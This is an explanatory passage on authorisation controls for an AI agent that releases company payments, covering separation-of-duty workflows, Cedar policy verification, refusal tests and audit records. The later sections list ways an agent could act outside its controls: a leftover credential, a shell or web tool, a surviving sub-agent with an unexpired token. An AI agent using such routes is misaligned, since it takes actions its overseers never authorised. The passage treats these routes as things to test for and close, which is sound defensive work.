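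Real workflows usually have few steps. If a workflow has k steps and at least k people can do a particular step, someone will always be free for it, so a program can assign that step last and only try combinations for the others. A 14,000-euro payment has three steps: a draft and two approvals. Alice is the only drafter, and Bob and Dana can each give either approval, which makes 1 × 2 × 2 = 4 combinations. Only the two in which Bob and Dana each give one approval are valid. If any of the three is absent, no valid combination remains.

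Suppose the company hires Erin, who can both draft and approve, and bans people from approving their own drafts at any amount. The channel can now send a large payment if any one person is away all day. It can still get stuck if absences change during the day:

1. Alice is away in the morning, so Erin drafts the payment.
2. Alice returns at noon, but Bob goes home ill.
3. Dana approves. Erin cannot, because she drafted the payment, so it has to wait for Bob.

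Wang and Li distinguish three kinds of absence. People may be away for the whole workflow, leave partway through, or come and go. Checking a design against either of the last two kinds is PSPACE-complete in general, but the company has only three steps and can list the possibilities by hand. A second clerk would solve the problem here, because Erin would no longer have to draft when Alice was away. For larger cases, *Resiliency Policies in Access Control Revisited* shows how to reuse fast workflow algorithms to check whether enough authorised people remain.

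### What could administrators do together?

In Alice's promotion, two managers each made a reasonable change, but the two changes together created a problem. Sasturkar, Yang and colleagues warn in *Policy Analysis for Administrative Role Based Access Control* that such interactions are hard to spot by reading the rules. They proved that finding out whether a group of administrators can give someone a particular role is PSPACE-complete.

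Jha, Li and colleagues reached the same result in *Towards Formal Verification of Role-Based Access Control Policies* and tested software on the problem. In their bank example, an employee cannot be a loan officer and a cashier at once, and different administrators manage the two roles. Their analysis confirmed that a loan officer cannot become a cashier unless the administrator for loan officers first removes the old role, so changing jobs takes at least two administrators.

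Much of the difficulty comes from rules that require someone not to have a role, because the search must then consider removing roles as well as adding them. Jha and colleagues made the search faster by first discarding rules that could not affect the answer. In one example with 100 roles and 250 rules, this left 20 rules, and an analysis that had not finished in 30 minutes took less than a second. A smaller example with 25 roles kept 57 of its 79 rules and took 73 seconds with a model checker, a program that searches a system's possible states. The number of relevant rules therefore matters more for running time than the size of the organisation.

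Attribute-based rules can be hard to check too. In *Safety Analysis in the NGAC Model*, Tan and Ray (2025) found that the safety question for Next Generation Access Control, which NIST is considering for agents, is coNP-complete under mild assumptions. Their algorithm was much faster than trying every possibility, but realistic examples of mutually exclusive attributes came close to its worst case.

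### Checking policies with Cedar

A company that writes its rules in Cedar can check some of them automatically. In June 2025, AWS released Cedar Analysis, a set of open-source tools that translate policies into formulas covering every possible request. A solver such as CVC5 then checks whether any request would break a stated property, whereas ordinary tests try only a few chosen requests.

For the two-approver rule, the company can write a reference policy that permits everything except what the rule forbids:

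```
permit (principal, action, resource);

forbid (
    principal,
    action == Action::"release_payment",
    resource
)
when {
    resource.amount > 10000 &&
    context.valid_approvals < 2
};
```

It then compares its live policies with this reference. If the live policies permit any request that the reference refuses, they break the rule. If someone types 100000 instead of 10000 in the live version, the solver can find a counterexample, such as a payment of 14,000 euros with one approval. Running the comparison after every edit would catch the mistake before the policy took effect.

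An error in the translation could make the analysis miss a problem or report one that does not exist. Torlak (2026) notes that testing alone rarely catches such errors and presents *SymCert*, a framework for building Cedar analyses with proofs of correctness that a computer can check.

Even a correct analysis of the policy assumes that the gateway's data is correct. Cedar receives valid_approvals as a number, so if a bug makes the gateway count Bob twice, Cedar will permit the payment and the proof about the policy will still be valid. Cedar also evaluates one request at a time, so it would not detect Alice's promotion unless the request included the payment's history.

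### Tests that must end in a refusal

The company therefore also needs to test the running system with calls that it should refuse. Testers should send most of these calls straight to the gateway, because if they only ask the agent to misbehave, the language model may decline and leave the gateway's rule untested.

| Test | Required result | What the audit record must hold |
|---|---|---|
| **Self-approval through the agent.** Dana has the agent draft a 14,000-euro payment, then she and Bob approve it | The gateway counts only Bob's approval | The person behind each draft and edit, every approval, and the reason for excluding Dana's |
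| **Changed arguments.** Bob approves, the tester changes the account number, then Dana approves | Neither version has two approvals | Every version with its digest, who or what changed it, and the digest each approver accepted |
| **Role revoked in mid-task.** Bob approves, an administrator removes his approver role, then Dana approves | The payment waits for another approver | Who changed the role and when, and the roles the gateway read before deciding |
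| **Cached answer.** Bob gets the salary total, then Alice asks the same question | Alice gets a refusal | The answer's sources, its permitted readers, everyone who received it, and whether it came from the cache |
| **Surviving sub-agent.** Alice withdraws her grant, then the invoice checker uses an unexpired token for her task | The gateway refuses the call | The checker's parent and grant, the time of the withdrawal, and every later attempt |

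Zhou and Zhang point out that a successful run may not include a timeout or two simultaneous requests. Testers should cause these on purpose. For example, they could remove Bob's role while the gateway is checking Dana's approval, or have two agents try to spend the last of a budget at the same time.

Each test also needs a counterpart that should succeed, because a gateway that refused every request would pass all five tests. For example, Bob should be able to get the cached salary total again, and the payment should go out if he keeps his role.

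### Records that explain a decision

The log fields that Kasselman and colleagues require show who asked for an action and whether the system allowed it. To explain the decision, an investigator also needs the facts and rules that applied at the time. For the test in which Bob loses his role, the record could look like this:

```
decision:    D-9134, 14:30:07
request:     release payment 740, version 1
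requester:   U-1007 (Alice), message M-482
rules:       payment policy, version 12
approvals:   Bob 14:20, Dana 14:30
roles:       Dana approver; Bob none
role change: Bob's approver role removed 14:25 by head of finance
result:      wait, 1 of 2 valid approvals
```

The company can test its records by running them through a separate copy of the rules. If the copy gives a different decision, either the record is incomplete or the gateway made a mistake. For actions that go ahead, the record should also show which version of the grant authorised them and whether the outside service confirmed the result.

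The agent's account should not be able to edit or delete records. Records should stay out of the server logs that Carol may read, because a record of Bob's question about salaries could reveal the answer. The record can omit the salary figure, since the cached-answer test requires only the answer's digest and sources.

### Violations that remain possible

A month without incidents is weak evidence that the rules work. Suppose the agent sends 200 payments, all with the right approvals, while its account also has an old credential that lets it pay anyone directly. The log shows no violations, but the agent could commit one at any time. Zhou and Zhang therefore recommend measuring the unauthorised effects that a system still allows as well as those that testers observe.

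Let P be the effects that the policy permits, E the effects that the controls allow and O the effects that occurred during testing. The company should measure three sets:

- O ∖ P, the violations that occurred;
- E ∖ P, the violations that are still possible;
- P ∖ E, the legitimate work that the controls block.

An agent that never tries anything wrong leaves O ∖ P empty, whatever its controls are like. To look for members of E ∖ P, a tester can log in with the agent's account, without the language model, and try every route to each restricted outcome. For payments, these routes include the payments tool, a general web-request tool, a shell command, a sub-agent and any credentials the account can read. The tester should do this in a copy of the system that uses a dummy bank. They should repeat the test with different people on duty, because a test in an ordinary week would miss what Dana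 can do alone while Alice is on holiday.

Such tests can find members of E ∖ P but cannot show that the set is empty. Zhou and Zhang give three conditions under which a program could check this in full: the policy and the tool descriptions must use a limited formal language, the descriptions must cover everything each tool could affect, and the agent must have no route around the controls. The payments tool could meet these conditions because it has a few fixed fields. A shell that runs any command probably could not, so the company should remove it from the agent's account or confine it to a container that cannot reach the bank.
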